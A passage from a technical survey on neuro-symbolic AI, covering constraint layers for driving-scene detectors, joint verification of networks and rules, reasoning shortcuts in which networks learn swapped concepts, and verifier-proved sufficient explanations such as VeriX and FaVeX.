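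These gains are small, and the table somewhat overstates them because it reports only the best result for each modified detector, from three weights for the penalty or nine thresholds for the correction. When a box had to overlap the true one by three quarters, the Łukasiewicz penalty made three of the six detectors worse.

### Other layers and their costs

Semantic probabilistic layers remove the forbidden combinations and keep the relative odds of the rest. In the simplest version, with independent scores, the traffic light has four possible descriptions: both colours (0.48), red only (0.32), green only (0.12) and neither (0.08). The layer sets "both colours" to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.52. Red only becomes 0.62, green only 0.23 and neither 0.15. The result doesn't depend on the order of the labels, so the layer can't turn a likely red into a green as the cap did. In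 *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) group these layers with algorithms that restrict a language model to text that fits a given grammar.

The sum over permitted descriptions takes the most computation. With 41 labels, it has nearly five million terms, too many for a program to list for every box. The program therefore compiles the rules beforehand into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results across terms. For some sets of rules, the circuit is also too large.

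Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, argue that neither these layers nor CCN+ scale to large problems. Another difficulty with CCN+ is that it represents a variable with many possible values as a separate yes-or-no label for each value, whereas CASPER works on the variable directly. In one example, a network gives the colour of a shape probabilities of 0.3 for yellow, 0.5 for a second colour and 0.2 for a third, while the rules require yellow. The layer changes yellow to 0.405 and the second colour to 0.395, just above and below their average, so yellow becomes the most probable. It always picks the permitted value that the network ranked highest. With several variables, it goes through them in a fixed order and derives extra rules in advance, as CCN+ does.

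Konathala and colleagues compared methods for finding routes across 30 × 30 maps. The exact methods timed out, the approximate ones produced a valid route less than 7 per cent of the time, and CASPER always produced one.

On its own, the averaging keeps training from correcting some of the network's mistakes. While the second colour is ahead, the corrected scores depend only on the sum of 0.3 and 0.5, so the ordinary loss can't train the network to put yellow ahead. Konathala and colleagues restore the missing signal by adding a penalty on the distance between the scores before and after correction.

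Stoian and co-authors extended constraint layers from labels to numbers. Their networks generate artificial tables, such as patient records, whose rows have to make sense. One constraint they used is that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading must be at least as high as the lowest. If a network produces 11.2 for the highest and 12.0 for the lowest, a layer can keep the lowest reading and raise the highest to 12.0. With more inequalities, the layer goes through the columns in order and moves each number into the range that the earlier ones allow. The usual alternative, throwing away bad rows and generating new ones, might never finish, as Stoian explained in a talk that Belle, Benedikt and colleagues summarise in *Logic and Neural Networks*.

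A later version of the layer also accepts "or" between inequalities, so the permitted values may form separate regions. Stoian reported that this did not slow down row generation. The extra computation happens earlier, when a program compiles the constraints. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) allows nonlinear constraints by repeatedly adjusting the output until the violation is as small as required. Its guarantee holds only under certain mathematical conditions.

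### Does the layer make the network more accurate?

Developers of these layers mostly report that accuracy improves. The CCN+ team tested their method on 19 datasets, including driving, and found that it outperformed both ordinary networks and the best earlier methods. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package offering such layers, reports results from three applications. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised mean average precision from 28.8 to 30.3. For generated tables, a measure of how useful the data are for training other models rose from 0.430 to 0.458, averaged over five kinds of generator and five datasets. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes a layer for rules that mix logic and numbers. It reports substantial gains when training data are scarce, but also a trade-off between tight constraints and accuracy.

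Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, got less encouraging results on artificial tasks. They generated random rules, each involving three of 15 yes-or-no labels, and data that always obeyed the rules. They compared an ordinary network with three alternatives. The first had a CCN+ layer. The second used a solver to replace each forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. The third was not given the rules and predicted the labels one at a time, basing each prediction on the previous labels. The table gives the change in the percentage of examples with all 15 labels right.

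| Rules | CCN+ layer | Solver | Label by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 |
| 45 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 |
| 60 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 |

The changes for CCN+ are about as large as their standard errors. In a separate test with 30 rules, the effect of CCN+ went from +0.8 points with 80 training examples to −1.3 with 16,000. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that CCN+ suffers because it corrects one label at a time. The layer for numbers did worse, raising the average error by about 38 per cent with a moderate set of constraints, while exact repair lowered it by 3 per cent. With more constraints, the layer's compilation ran out of time.

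But this test favours the solver. Every correct answer obeys the rules, so an output that breaks one is already wrong, and repairing it can't reduce the share of completely correct outputs. On ROAD-R, where the measure scores each label separately, a repair can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and making the fewest changes did reduce accuracy. Buleshnyi and colleagues also used the same nearest-answer repair to make their data obey the rules. Their results better support the claim that the fixed order in CCN+ can do harm than the claim that exact repair would help on real images.

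The label-by-label model's results perhaps raise the bigger doubt about the value of constraint layers. The model learned the rules from examples and broke them in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for the ordinary network, and it was the most accurate throughout. It doesn't guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, but a solver could repair the few violations. When data are plentiful and the rules are simple patterns in the labels, a designer may want a constraint layer for its guarantee but can't count on it for accuracy.

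### Consistent and false

A constraint layer guarantees the relation between the outputs for every input, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs are correct. If the light is green but the network scores red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, the layer changes the output to "red", which obeys the rule but is false.

A prediction can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. Nearly five million descriptions satisfy the ROAD-R rules, and at most one is right for a given box. A network that called every box a stopped car in its own lane would presumably satisfy all 243 rules. The same problem occurs in Sudoku, where Konathala and colleagues report that CASPER completed 66 per cent of boards correctly. The layer makes every completed grid obey the rules, so the remaining grids were valid but did not solve the puzzle correctly.

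*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) calls a network symbol-correct if the symbols it passes to the rules match the true ones. No output layer can check this, because its only input is the network's scores. *CAffNet* (2026), which describes a layer for linear constraints, warns that a guarantee of meeting the listed constraints doesn't show that the list is complete.

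The safety rule also explains the system's output, but only for the last step of the calculation. If a driver asks why the system dropped "green", the correct answer is that red scored 0.8 and red and green exclude each other, because that is what the layer computed. The rule doesn't explain why red scored 0.8.

### Verifying the network and the rules together

Even with the output layer, a tiny change to the image could also flip the answer from "red" to "green", since both answers obey the rule. Checking for this requires a verifier, because it depends on the network. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) showed how to analyse a network and its symbolic part in one run.

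Their driving example has two networks that look at the same image. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front. The other divides its confidence between braking and accelerating. The rules require braking if there is a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions. The system does not correct anything. It calculates the probability that the outputs obey the rules:

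P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

The first term covers braking, which is always allowed. The second covers accelerating on a clear road. With brake at 0.7, accelerate at 0.3, red at 0.6 and car at 0.8, P is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

A verifier first calculates a range for each score over all small changes to the image. Suppose it finds brake between 0.6 and 0.9, accelerate between 0.1 and 0.4, red between 0.3 and 0.4, and car between 0.1 and 0.2. It then passes these ranges through the formula as it would through a layer. The lowest value of P is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. The highest is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.152, which is impossible for a probability. These bounds are loose because the calculation ignores the fact that the brake and accelerate scores add up to 1. With that fact included, P lies between 0.792 and 0.963. Manginas and colleagues call an image robust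 if P stays above 0.5, so the loose lower bound of 0.648 is enough here.

Manginas and colleagues could append the compiled rules to the networks and export everything as one file, because the rules consist only of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Existing verifiers can read the file if they support its operations. The team chose a tool that computes interval bounds because they wanted a method that scales to large problems. Marabou, which they included only for comparison, didn't support some of the operations, so they ran it on a network without the rules.

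Exact bounds are much harder to get. The probability that the rule "exactly one of red and green" holds is r(1 − g) + g(1 − r), where r and g are the two scores. If both scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.32 to 0.72, but the true range is 0.48 to 0.52. Because the formula is linear in each score separately, its extreme values occur at corners, where every score is at one end of its range. Checking all the corners takes 4 evaluations for two scores and 2^n for n. Unless the rules have been compiled, each evaluation is a sum over all permitted combinations, which is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Manginas and colleagues conclude that exact verification is NP^#P-hard, which means, roughly, a search through exponentially many corners with a hard counting problem at each. Compiling the rules once removes the counting problem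 from later runs, but they still have to search the corners.

They measured how much the loose bounds reduced the share of cases proved robust, using a task of adding handwritten digits in which more digits mean a larger circuit. With two digits, the fast method and one with exact bounds for the symbolic part both proved 90.60 per cent of cases robust. With five, the fast method proved 76.67 per cent and the exact method 78.31 per cent, so giving up exactness in the symbolic part made little difference. For larger changes to the images, the exact method could not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours.

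The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from ROAD-R, with only the two rules above and none of the 243. The team had selected frames in which the car's recorded behaviour obeyed the rules. Both networks had six layers and were over 96 per cent accurate on test frames. Each check took under a tenth of a second.

| Largest change to a pixel | Frames proved robust (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 |
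| 0.00005 | 92.68 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 |

These changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph is 1/255, or about 0.004. The method proved nothing at a quarter of a step, so the proofs hardly go beyond the original frames. This doesn't show that the networks fail for changes of that size, because interval bounds through six layers are loose. The team expects that training the networks for verification would help a great deal.

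A frame can also pass the 0.5 threshold when its most likely labels break the rule. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for red, 0 for car, 0.4 for brake and 0.6 for accelerate. Then P is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the frame passes, but the most likely labels are "red light" and "accelerate". A constraint layer would have ruled that pair out, though neither method helps if the first network misses the light.

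## Models that obey the rules with the wrong concepts

The detectors in the ROAD-R experiments learned "red" from traffic lights that people had labelled red. Such labels are expensive, so many neuro-symbolic systems train without them. Their training examples give only the final answer, such as "stop", and the network can learn intermediate concepts like "red" only through the rules that connect them to that answer.

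A neuro-symbolic system can answer correctly and obey every rule while its concepts mean something other than their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this common failure, known as a reasoning shortcut.

The smallest example has two handwritten bits. A network reads each image as 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes the XOR of the two readings, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The training examples are pairs of images labelled with the correct XOR but not with the bits. The same network reads both images, so there are only four ways in which its readings can depend on the true bits:

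| It reads a 0 as | It reads a 1 as | XOR correct for every pair? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | No |

A network that reads each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0 takes (1, 0) for (0, 1) and (1, 1) for (0, 0), but still computes XOR correctly. More examples would not help, because this network gives the same answer for every possible pair as one that reads the bits correctly, so training can end with either.

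A network that takes in both images at once can learn more mappings. There are 256 maps from pairs of bits to pairs of bits, and 16 of them fit every label. One of the 15 unintended maps always outputs 0 as the first bit and the correct XOR as the second. A network that learns this map computes the XOR itself, and its "bits" no longer describe the individual images.

### Pedestrians and red lights

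BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images labeled with the actions open to the driver and the reasons for them. In a simplified version of the task, a network detects green lights, red lights and pedestrians. The car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Red lights and pedestrians have the same effect under this rule, so a network can label red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights and still always choose the right action. This is true even if the training images show every combination of the three concepts.

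The confusion becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network with different rules. Suppose they put it in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians:

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops, although it may go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on |

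Systems often learn wrong concepts in experiments too. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained several systems on MNIST-EvenOdd, which contains only some of the possible pairs of handwritten digits, each pair labelled with its sum. DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each sum by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce it, classified only 8 per cent of the digits correctly, and a system with a CCN+ constraint layer classified 3 per cent correctly. Random guessing would get about 10 per cent right.

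### Counting the unintended maps

Write g for the true concepts in an image, α(g) for the concepts that the network reports, and β(c) for the answer that the rules derive from concepts c. The map α is a shortcut if it differs from the identity and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps the network could learn that satisfy this equation, minus one for the identity. This count assumes that each image has definite concepts and that each combination of concepts has one correct answer.

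If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, the network can report any of the M in place of each one, which gives M^M possibilities. For XOR, two combinations give 0 and two give 1, which gives the 2^2 × 2^2 = 16 maps above. In the simplified driving task, one of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop", so a network that can learn any map has 7^7 − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts besides the correct map. Replacing a constraint loss such as semantic loss with a layer that enforces the rules removes none of these shortcuts, because they all obey the rules.

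Changing the training data can remove shortcuts. Suppose a network reads single digits and has two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the intended reading, without labels for individual digits. The first new sum fixes the meaning of 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

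Some rules leave more room for shortcuts than others. If the rule computes 2a + b from two bits a and b, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so a network that always gets the answer right must have read both bits correctly. If the rule computes "a or b", three of the four combinations give 1, so a network can mistake one of those three for another and still get the answer right.

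A third option is to restrict what the network can learn. If the pedestrian detector received only the parts of an image that show people, and the light detector only the part that shows the traffic light, getting every action right would require a correct pedestrian detector. But someone or something has to locate those parts first. Hand-drawn boxes are rarely available, and an object detector that can find pedestrians has usually been trained on pedestrian labels.

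### When correct answers are enough

If a task has no shortcuts of this kind, a model that fits the answers perfectly must have the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues state this theorem for unlimited training data, and it also requires that a system cannot gain confidence in an answer by mixing concepts that lead to different answers. For example, a network undecided between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) should not be able to make the system certain that the sum is 1. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet this condition, as do systems based on fuzzy logic with suitable operators.

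In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a result that also covers imperfect models and limited data, for a single network that reads k separate inputs, as in the XOR example. It requires the rules to give different answers for k copies of one concept and k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR does not, because both pairs give 0. When the condition holds, the share of wrong concepts is at most roughly the share of wrong answers raised to the power 1/k. For pairs of digits this is a square root, so a model that gets 1 per cent of sums wrong could still misread about 10 per cent of digits, up to a constant factor. The training data also matter. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 had shortcuts, even though addition meets the condition, because the data contained no pair of equal digits.

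Without such restrictions, correct answers do not limit how wrong the concepts can be. Yang and colleagues proved this in 2024 for networks that can learn any map, whenever some answer in the data is compatible with more than one combination of concepts. For example, "stop" is compatible with seven of the eight combinations.

The proof can use an image that shows only a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian only" a probability of one in a million and gives "red light only" the rest. Both combinations mean "stop", so the system is certain of the right answer and its loss on the answer is zero. The usual loss on the concepts is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true combination, here about 13.8. Making that probability smaller raises this loss without limit and leaves the answer unchanged. The theorem shows only that such a network exists. Training may well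 find a better one, but we can't infer that it has from the accuracy of the answers.

### Symmetries in the rules

The XOR swap works because exchanging 0 and 1 leaves the rule intact. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study such symmetries by treating the meanings of the concepts as a constraint problem. The unknowns are the names that the network gives to each kind of image, the rules are the constraints, and a shortcut is any solution other than the intended one.

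In one example, the network sees images of the digits 0 to 3. Its readings of the 0 and the 3 must add up to 3, and so must its readings of the 1 and the 2. If it reads each image as a different digit from 0 to 3, there are eight solutions. It can read either pair of images as 0 and 3 and the other pair as 1 and 2, with the digits in either order within each pair. Requiring the network to read the 1 correctly leaves two solutions, and requiring it to read the 0 correctly as well leaves only the intended one.

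One check for symmetry is to exchange two names in the intended solution. If the rules still hold, there is a shortcut, but a shortcut can exist even when every such exchange breaks a rule. For example, the rules might require each of three readings to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The intended readings are 0, 1, 2, and exchanging any two names breaks a rule. Shifting all three names by one gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies the rules, and so does shifting them by two, which gives 2, 0, 1.

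Takemura and colleagues attribute shortcuts to symmetries, but one of their own examples has a different cause. The rules are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and the available names are 0 to 4. A network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Exchanging names cannot produce this solution, because 2 and 4 are both read as 3. Only the intended solution remains if we assume that the network uses each name exactly once, but ordinary training does not stop a network from giving two digits the same name.

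The team's checking program takes the rules and the intended meanings and searches for another solution. It took about half a second or less on eight tasks with up to 21 concepts, but the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all sets of rules. The program found the single shortcut for XOR and reached its limit of 10,000 solutions for BDD-OIA. The BDD-OIA search used a few artificial examples instead of the real dataset, which might rule out many of those solutions.

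When the program finds a shortcut, a second procedure removes it by fixing the meaning of one concept, and repeats this until only the intended solution is left. For BDD-OIA it fixed all 21 concepts, so the rules had done nothing to determine what the concepts meant. The procedure doesn't look for the smallest sufficient set, and fewer might have been enough. (Takemura and colleagues also report that it failed on a task with eight concepts. As they describe it, this should be impossible, since after eight steps there is nothing left to vary.)

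### Diagnosis

Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released a set of test tasks called rsbench in 2024. It covers arithmetic, logical patterns and driving, and has labels for the concepts, so researchers can measure shortcuts directly. It also includes a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a model. The program turns the conditions on α into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network processes separate objects separately. Even so, Takemura and colleagues say the method is infeasible for larger tasks, because it lists every combination of true concepts. A task with 18 concepts of three values each has about 387 million combinations.

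The best way to diagnose a trained model is to compare its concepts with labelled ones. rsbench also measures collapse, the share of available concept values that the model never uses. DeepProbLog's collapse on MNIST-EvenOdd was 67 per cent, equivalent to using about three of the ten digits. But collapse does not detect the XOR swap, where it is zero because the network still uses both values.

Developers who lack concept labels can train several models from different starting weights and compare the concepts they learn. If the models give the same answers but use different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut, though matching concepts don't rule out a shortcut that all the models share.

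### What the remedies assume

The direct remedy is to label some concepts. In the XOR task, one image labelled "0" is enough to rule out the swap, provided the network reads all zeros the same way. In the worst case, when the network can treat every combination of concepts differently, people would have to label every combination. Developers can get labels from a large pretrained model instead, but such models make mistakes even on basic concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, concept labels prevented all shortcuts on arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on BDD-OIA. None of the four types of remedy that researchers had tried on BDD-OIA prevented all shortcuts there.

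An additional rule is sometimes as effective as labels. The ROAD-R rule "not both red and green" would stop the network from confusing pedestrians with red lights if the training data included pedestrians in front of green lights. A network that confused the two would have to report such a scene as both red and green, which the rule forbids. But someone has to find a true rule that treats the two concepts differently.

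Training on several tasks at once also adds rules, but it requires labels for the answers to each task. Marconato and colleagues claim that for the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, also learning the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the intended reading. This is wrong because a network could read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3. Both the sums and the products would still be right, as neither depends on the order of the digits. A third task, asking whether the first digit is larger, would exclude this shortcut.

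Some remedies need no extra labels. For example, training can require a second network to reconstruct the image from the concepts. This rules out shortcuts that merge two digits into one, because the merged concept does not determine which digit to draw. It does not rule out the XOR swap, since the second network can learn to draw a 1 when it receives the concept 0.

If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and rewards them for solving the task with different concepts. In the driving example, one network might classify every reason for stopping as a pedestrian and another as a red light. Their average is uncertain about both concepts but still confident about green lights. People can then label the concepts the average is least certain about, which takes fewer labels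 than choosing concepts at random. The method depends on the networks finding different shortcuts, because if they all find the same one, their average will be confident even though it is wrong.

A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because most systems assign each concept an independent probability. For the pair (1, 0) in the XOR task, the network should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. If each bit instead has an independent probability of one half, all four pairs get a quarter, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the correct XOR gets a probability of only one half.

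Andolfi and Giunchiglia tie each concept to a few labelled examples. Their network turns an image into a point z in a space with many dimensions. The average of the points for a concept's labelled examples is its prototype, m. The probability of a concept for a new image is proportional to

e^(−‖z − m‖²),

where ‖z − m‖ is the distance from the image's point to the prototype. If an image is at a squared distance of 1 from "triangle" and 3 from "circle", and there are no other options, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The rules still guide training on unlabelled images, but to read a 4 as a 5, the network would have to place it near the labelled 5.

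The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores, averaged over the concepts. Kand-Logic is a task about patterns of coloured shapes. The first two tasks had one labelled example per concept. The middle column is a control in which the network trained beforehand on the labelled examples and, for the first two tasks, on more than 150 altered copies as well.

| Task | Standard (%) | Trained on the labelled examples first (%) | Prototypes (%) |
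|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| BDD-OIA | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The result on MNIST-EvenOdd is impressive. On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement came from having labelled examples, and prototypes added only three points. On BDD-OIA, the score doubled but remained very low, even though people had labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 images. The reported variation was about as large as the score.

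On MNIST-EvenOdd, other remedies could match prototypes in two of three systems when combined. Labelling every 4 and 9 and encouraging the network to use a wide range of concepts brought DeepProbLog to 96 per cent and a second system to 98, but the third reached only 31. Prototypes brought all three to at least 95 per cent with far fewer labels.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one example per concept excludes as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of that concept. They assume for the proof that all images of a concept end up closest to the same prototype. This is plausible for digits and simple shapes, but less so for pedestrians, who can be near, far away or half hidden behind a car. The method also needs an example of nearly every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 per cent when one concept had no example, and to 42 per cent when two had none.

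### What a verifier would need

If a car's network has swapped the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", the car still stops when a pedestrian steps in front of it, but the system gives "red light" as the reason. This explanation is easy to read and correctly describes the computation, because the red-light concept triggered the rule, but it is wrong about what was on the road.

A verifier that checked the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" would prove it for both the intended network and the swapped one. For the swapped network, it would also prove the ambulance's rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", but the proof would apply to images that the network labels as containing a pedestrian, which actually show red lights. A specification that refers only to the network's own concepts and actions can't expose the mistake.

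The specification would also have to say what the image shows. One way to do this is with a specification network g for pedestrians, like the earlier one for stop signs:

if g(x) = pedestrian, then f reports a pedestrian, for every image x.

The swapped network f breaks this rule on any image of a pedestrian alone that g recognises, so a complete verifier would eventually find a counterexample. But if the developers of g had also trained it only on driving actions, g could have learned the same swap, and the proof would then succeed. Marconato and colleagues warn of this problem when verification relies on concepts from another network.

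To avoid this, developers have to train g on labelled pedestrians. They could also use those labels to test f directly, and a few photographs would expose a complete swap without a verifier. A verifier would be more useful against partial errors. For example, it could prove that f still reports a pedestrian after every small change to a labelled photograph.

Developers can also check the task before they train a network. If a program like the one by Takemura and colleagues proves that the rules and training examples allow only the intended meanings, correct answers become evidence of correct concepts. But the proof applies only to a network that gets every answer right, and tests can only estimate how close a real network comes to that.

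## Explanations proved by a verifier

If a network has swapped the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", its explanation for stopping is readable but false. An explanation based on parts of the input, such as pixels, instead of concepts can avoid this mistake. A verifier can then prove properties of that explanation.

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features that, held fixed, provably keeps the model's answer the same while the others vary within stated limits. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it for a network f, an input x and a distance ε. A set S of features is sufficient if

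f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that equals x on S and lies within ε of x,

where f gives the predicted class. Local robustness is the special case in which S is empty and every feature may vary, so existing verifiers can check the condition for any given set. The set of all features is always sufficient, because then nothing varies, but it explains nothing. The difficulty is to find a small one.

### Freeing one feature at a time

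Suppose a car brakes if it is moving (x1) and there is a pedestrian (x2) or a red light (x3) ahead:

f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

All three are true, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the car brakes. Any feature that we free may become 0.

The usual method, the deletion algorithm, starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt is one query to a verifier. In the order 1, 2, 3 it goes like this:

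- Free x1. If x1 becomes 0, the car does not brake, so x1 must stay fixed.
- Free x2. The car is moving and the light is red, so it brakes with or without a pedestrian. x2 stays free.
- Free x3 as well. Now x2 and x3 can both be 0, and the car does not brake. x3 must stay fixed.

The explanation is {1, 3}, "the car was moving and the light was red". In the order 1, 3, 2, the algorithm frees x3 first and ends with {1, 2}, "the car was moving and there was a pedestrian". Which explanation the user sees depends only on the deletion order, since both are correct and neither contains a feature that we could drop.

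The algorithm never needs to recheck a feature it kept, because later steps only free more features, so the counterexample that showed the feature was needed remains valid. One pass, with one query per feature, therefore gives a set from which no feature can be removed.

That set may still not be the smallest possible. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1), freeing x1 first leaves {2, 3}, and removing either feature from that set would break the guarantee. Freeing x1 last leaves the smaller set {1}.

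### Scores and samples

Most explanation tools give each feature a score. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's answers near the input and uses that model's weights as scores. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and scores each one by the average change in the output when it is added. These scores usually come from approximations or sampling and do not guarantee that the highest-scoring features determine the answer.

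An exact score wouldn't provide one either. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the braking rule gives x1 a SHAP score of 4/6 and x2 and x3 a score of 1/6 each. The function (4x1 + x2 + x3)/6 has the same scores. But if a car braked whenever that function reached one half, x1 alone would be sufficient, which it is not under the original rule.

Anchors and SIS, two other well-known methods, do look for sufficient sets, but they test them on samples. Bassan and colleagues ran both on 100 images each of handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. Anchors' sets were provably sufficient for 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the signs and 3 per cent of the photographs. The figures for SIS were 22, 6 and 0 per cent. This test is stricter than Anchors' own standard, which is to be right with high probability. Sampling was not always faster, as SIS took 323 seconds per digit and the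 verified method took 122.

### From VeriX to larger networks

Researchers had used the deletion idea on other kinds of model before Wu and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in VeriX, published in 2023. VeriX frees pixels one by one, letting each vary within a distance ε of its original value, and calls a verifier each time. A 28 × 28 image of a digit needs 784 queries, each of which can take exponential time in the worst case. Later work has mostly tried to make the queries faster or reduce their number.

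Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for these explanations by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave similarly, and the smaller network outputs a range of scores that always contains the original network's scores. Any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

Their example has three inputs, set to (0, 1, 1), and two classes with scores of 15 and 46. With features 2 and 3 fixed and feature 1 free between 0 and 1, the first score lies between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. The second class always wins, so {2, 3} is sufficient. Merging all three hidden neurons widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59, which still do not overlap. With only feature 3 fixed, the merged network gives 4–28 and 17–59. These overlap, which settles nothing. Splitting the merged neuron into two gives 8–22 and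 37–55, which proves that feature 3 alone is sufficient. (The example simplifies the merging in a way that is not sound in general. The full method also bounds the error that merging introduces.)

When the ranges overlap, the program tests the small network's counterexample on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the small network's neurons and repeats the check.

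This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for photographs, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. The explanations were also much smaller under a time limit. After 100 seconds, the ordinary deletion algorithm's explanation of a digit still contained 409 of the 784 pixels, while the new method's contained 204. Both would reach the same explanation given unlimited time, so the new method's was smaller only because it had got further by then.

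*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that uses three other shortcuts. FaVeX first tries to free large batches of pixels with one query, halving any batch that fails, and tests pixels one by one only after a single pixel has failed. It reuses the case splits from the previous query, since consecutive queries differ by only a pixel or so. When it searches for a counterexample, it starts from the input that has come closest to being one so far and changes only the new pixels.

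The table compares FaVeX with deleting one pixel at a time, as in VeriX. Both used the same verifier. Distances are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The last four rows use a modified definition, discussed below.

| ReLUs in the network | Images | Distance ε | Pixels in the explanation | One at a time (s) | FaVeX (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 21 |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 26 |
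| 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 48 |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 30 |
| 100 | Photographs | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 14 |
| About 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 | 1,165 | 613 |
| About 25,000 | Photographs | 8/255 | 462 | 1,288 | 1,151 |
| About 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 | 7,980 | 4,447 |
| About 230,000 | Photographs | 16/255 | 733 | 6,869 | 6,533 |

FaVeX is over 30 times faster in one row of the table but cuts the time by only 5 per cent in the last row. The largest network has 17.2 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to be easy to verify, but an explanation still took an average of 74 minutes for a digit and 109 minutes for a photograph. Each average covers only three images.

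Those explanations are hard to use because they cover most of the image, 58 per cent for a digit and about 72 per cent for a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels.

Deletion order matters as much on real images as in the braking example. For the traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, VeriX's order left an average of 737 pixels in the explanation, while the best order that De Palma and colleagues tried left 352. With 100 ReLUs, the figures were 852 and 287. Someone who saw only the larger explanations would think the network needed most of the image.

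Another problem is that the verifier can run out of time, in which case the ordinary algorithm keeps the pixel. The explanation remains sufficient, but the pixel may be unnecessary. On the largest network, with 60 seconds per query, the ordinary algorithm ran for 4 hours on a digit and 7 hours on a photograph without finding a single counterexample, so it had no evidence that any of the pixels it kept was needed.

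De Palma and colleagues modify the definition to mark such a pixel "unknown" and let it vary in later queries. The larger set of inputs makes counterexamples easier to find, so those queries finish sooner. For photographs, an average of 467 of the 733 pixels had a counterexample, and the other 266 were unknown.

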